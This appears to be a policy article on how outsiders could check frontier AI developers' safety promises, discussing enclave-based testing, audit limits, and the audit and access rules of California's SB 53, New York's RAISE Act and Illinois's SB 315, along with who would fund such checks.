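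These technologies cannot fully check a promise to protect weights, because attestation reports and key logs cover only the enclaves that receive the weights. A readable copy left on a training server would not appear in either. Auditors can look for such copies and try to steal one, and Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers who disclose a theft. A developer's claim to have excluded certain data is hard to check for the same reason, since the developer could have used data that the proof does not cover.

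Internal controls involve people as well as software, so a test in an enclave can cover only part of them. An auditor with months of access might confirm that a company's own evaluations are reproducible and that staff followed the release procedure for one model. According to Brundage and colleagues, such an auditor could still miss problems in systems outside the sample, or a long-running effort to hide something.

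Some developers have not promised outside verification of their safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for outside verification that its safeguards meet its threshold. The company said it might show unredacted publications to vetted testers and government agencies, but it did not mention having anyone test the safeguards.

The promise to halt is the hardest to check, because it describes what a company would do in a situation that may not have arisen. An auditor can find out whether the threshold is precise, who has the authority to stop a training run, and whether test results reach that person. If the company later announced a halt, outsiders could check it with records of computing use. Brundage and colleagues mention data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. A data centre could use one to send out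 a small, agreed signal showing that it was still running an audited model and had not started training another, without letting anyone send commands in.

In January 2026 they thought the level of auditing with continuous oversight of the whole company might be feasible by early 2027, and the level designed to catch deliberate deception by late 2027. Both estimates assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

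### Nobody has to agree to a test

The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before GPT-5's release, it found over a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. But the think tank CEPA notes that the institute has no power to impose decisions on companies. It tests models before release because developers have agreed to let it.

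Enclaves do not change this. The code runs only if both sides approve it, so a developer can veto an awkward question.

An earlier OpenMined project with Dailymotion, the French video platform, shows how much these checks depend on the company's cooperation. Outside researchers asked to study whether its algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed their code and let it run, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner report that the arrangement avoided an extensive legal review. They also note that the company could have refused the research question in every OpenMined deployment up to then.

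A developer could therefore approve only the tests it expected to pass, and every published result would still be genuine. One remedy would be to log refused proposals alongside completed tests, with a short description that reveals no prompts. A developer with good reasons for a refusal could explain them in the log.

The parties also need a pass mark, which the law rarely sets. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive standards in existing regulations, which generally require companies only to have some kind of safety policy. A company that sets its own threshold can put it just above its latest model's score. Some researchers have proposed that governments set the acceptable level of risk and leave private bodies to work out how to stay below it. For chemical weapons, someone would still have to turn that level into a figure like the 5% in the example, and experts could reasonably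 disagree about that figure.

### A reason to grant less access?

One serious criticism of these tools is that a developer that might have let auditors read its records and question its staff could instead offer them an enclave that releases one score, and then advertise an independent audit. The company would risk less embarrassment, and most of the public would not notice the difference.

A company could use research on auditing to argue for this. Goyal and colleagues suggest that if a developer will not expose a model's inner workings, the two sides could ask whether more queries or computing power would make up for the missing access. That is a sensible way to negotiate, but a company could quote the suggestion and leave out the tasks on which extra queries did not help.

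Beers and Toner see the technology as a way to get researchers more access. They argue that developers can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for turning researchers away. OpenMined, which has an interest in the answer, similarly argued to a US government agency in 2023 that companies no longer have to choose between giving full access and giving none.

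"Conclusive" was a strong word even then, and researchers have since extracted keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD processors. Those attacks are a good reason for a developer not to put its best weights in someone else's building. They are a weaker reason to refuse a test altogether, because the developer can host the enclave itself, as Google did, and leave most of the extra risk to the evaluator.

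Whether an enclave improves outside scrutiny probably depends on what access outsiders had before. It clearly helps an evaluator who could only send prompts to an API, but it would be a poor replacement for reading incident reports and interviewing engineers. A legal minimum for auditors' access would prevent that kind of substitution, and Illinois has now written one.

### What three state laws require

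California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety framework and follow it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
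| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Outsiders' access | The developer describes how it uses third parties | The developer describes this "in detail" | The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions |
| Trade secrets | The developer may redact what it publishes, but must justify the cuts and keep the originals for five years | The same | The same, and the developer may also restrict how the auditor works |

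The rules on frameworks and reports in California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), give outside evaluators no right of access. A developer must explain its approach to third-party assessment and summarise how far outsiders were involved with each new model, but it could probably comply by reporting very little involvement. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A signed test record would help show that a published score was false.

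New York's lawmakers replaced much of their original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. One such violation is when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. A promise to halt development could therefore become enforceable once a company writes it into its framework, although a vague promise would be hard to enforce.

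Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law.

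The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer impose security rules in return, such as limiting note-taking and copying or requiring the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. According to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. However, the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain some.

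The audit clause covers "materials" and does not mention running the model. An auditor could argue that a test is reasonably necessary to check a claim about a danger threshold, and the developer could reply that its records are enough. The clause also protects only the developer's secrets, so an auditor who brought secret prompts into the company would have to negotiate protection for them.

An enclave could solve that problem, and a developer could probably count it as one of its security rules, since the Act's list of examples is open-ended. But that flexibility might also let a developer insist on an enclave for material an auditor needs to read in full. The auditor would then have to argue that the restriction denied access to something reasonably necessary. Courts and auditors have no experience with this clause yet, because the first audits are more than a year away.

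DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and that independent audits are under consideration. Illinois would let developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules included audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### How voluntary checks could become expected

In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose voluntary technical standards many American companies follow. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will use PySyft and later tools to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential, and the work will inform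 voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement does not name a participating developer, a budget or a deadline, and its example is measuring AI's effect on productivity, not dangerous capabilities.

The agreement could still matter because all three state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. If NIST published a standard for tests in enclaves, each company would have to explain publicly how it used the standard, or why it didn't. Illinois auditors, who must follow generally accepted standards and best practices, would have a reason to ask for such tests. Illinois also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", and a signed test record would fit easily in those summaries.

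Customers could add pressure sooner than lawmakers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle quickly whether ordinary insurance covers harm from AI, since businesses that knew they were uninsured would have a financial reason to prefer audited models. A signed record would suit these buyers because their software could check it automatically. Government purchasing would not reach every developer, since some do not sell to governments and a few may not release products at all.

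### Who would pay

Running a test costs little compared with the rest of an audit. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues reported, 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from their small model would cost about $58 in a processor enclave. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year.

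In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, whichever side starts the enclave pays for it. That works for a single test, but somebody also has to maintain the software, rebuild it to check the hashes, and keep trying to break it. Every evaluator and developer would benefit from this work, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund the research together, including independent teams that try to forge attestation reports.

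Developers are the easiest source of funding, but paying for the tools that check them could give them influence over those tools. New York offers a possible model. Its financial regulator will run a new AI office and divide the costs among large developers, and no developer can withhold its share because it dislikes a finding. The levy pays only for administering the Act, so it may not cover a shared enclave service. But the office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, and it might be able to support such a service if it asked developers to report attested test results.
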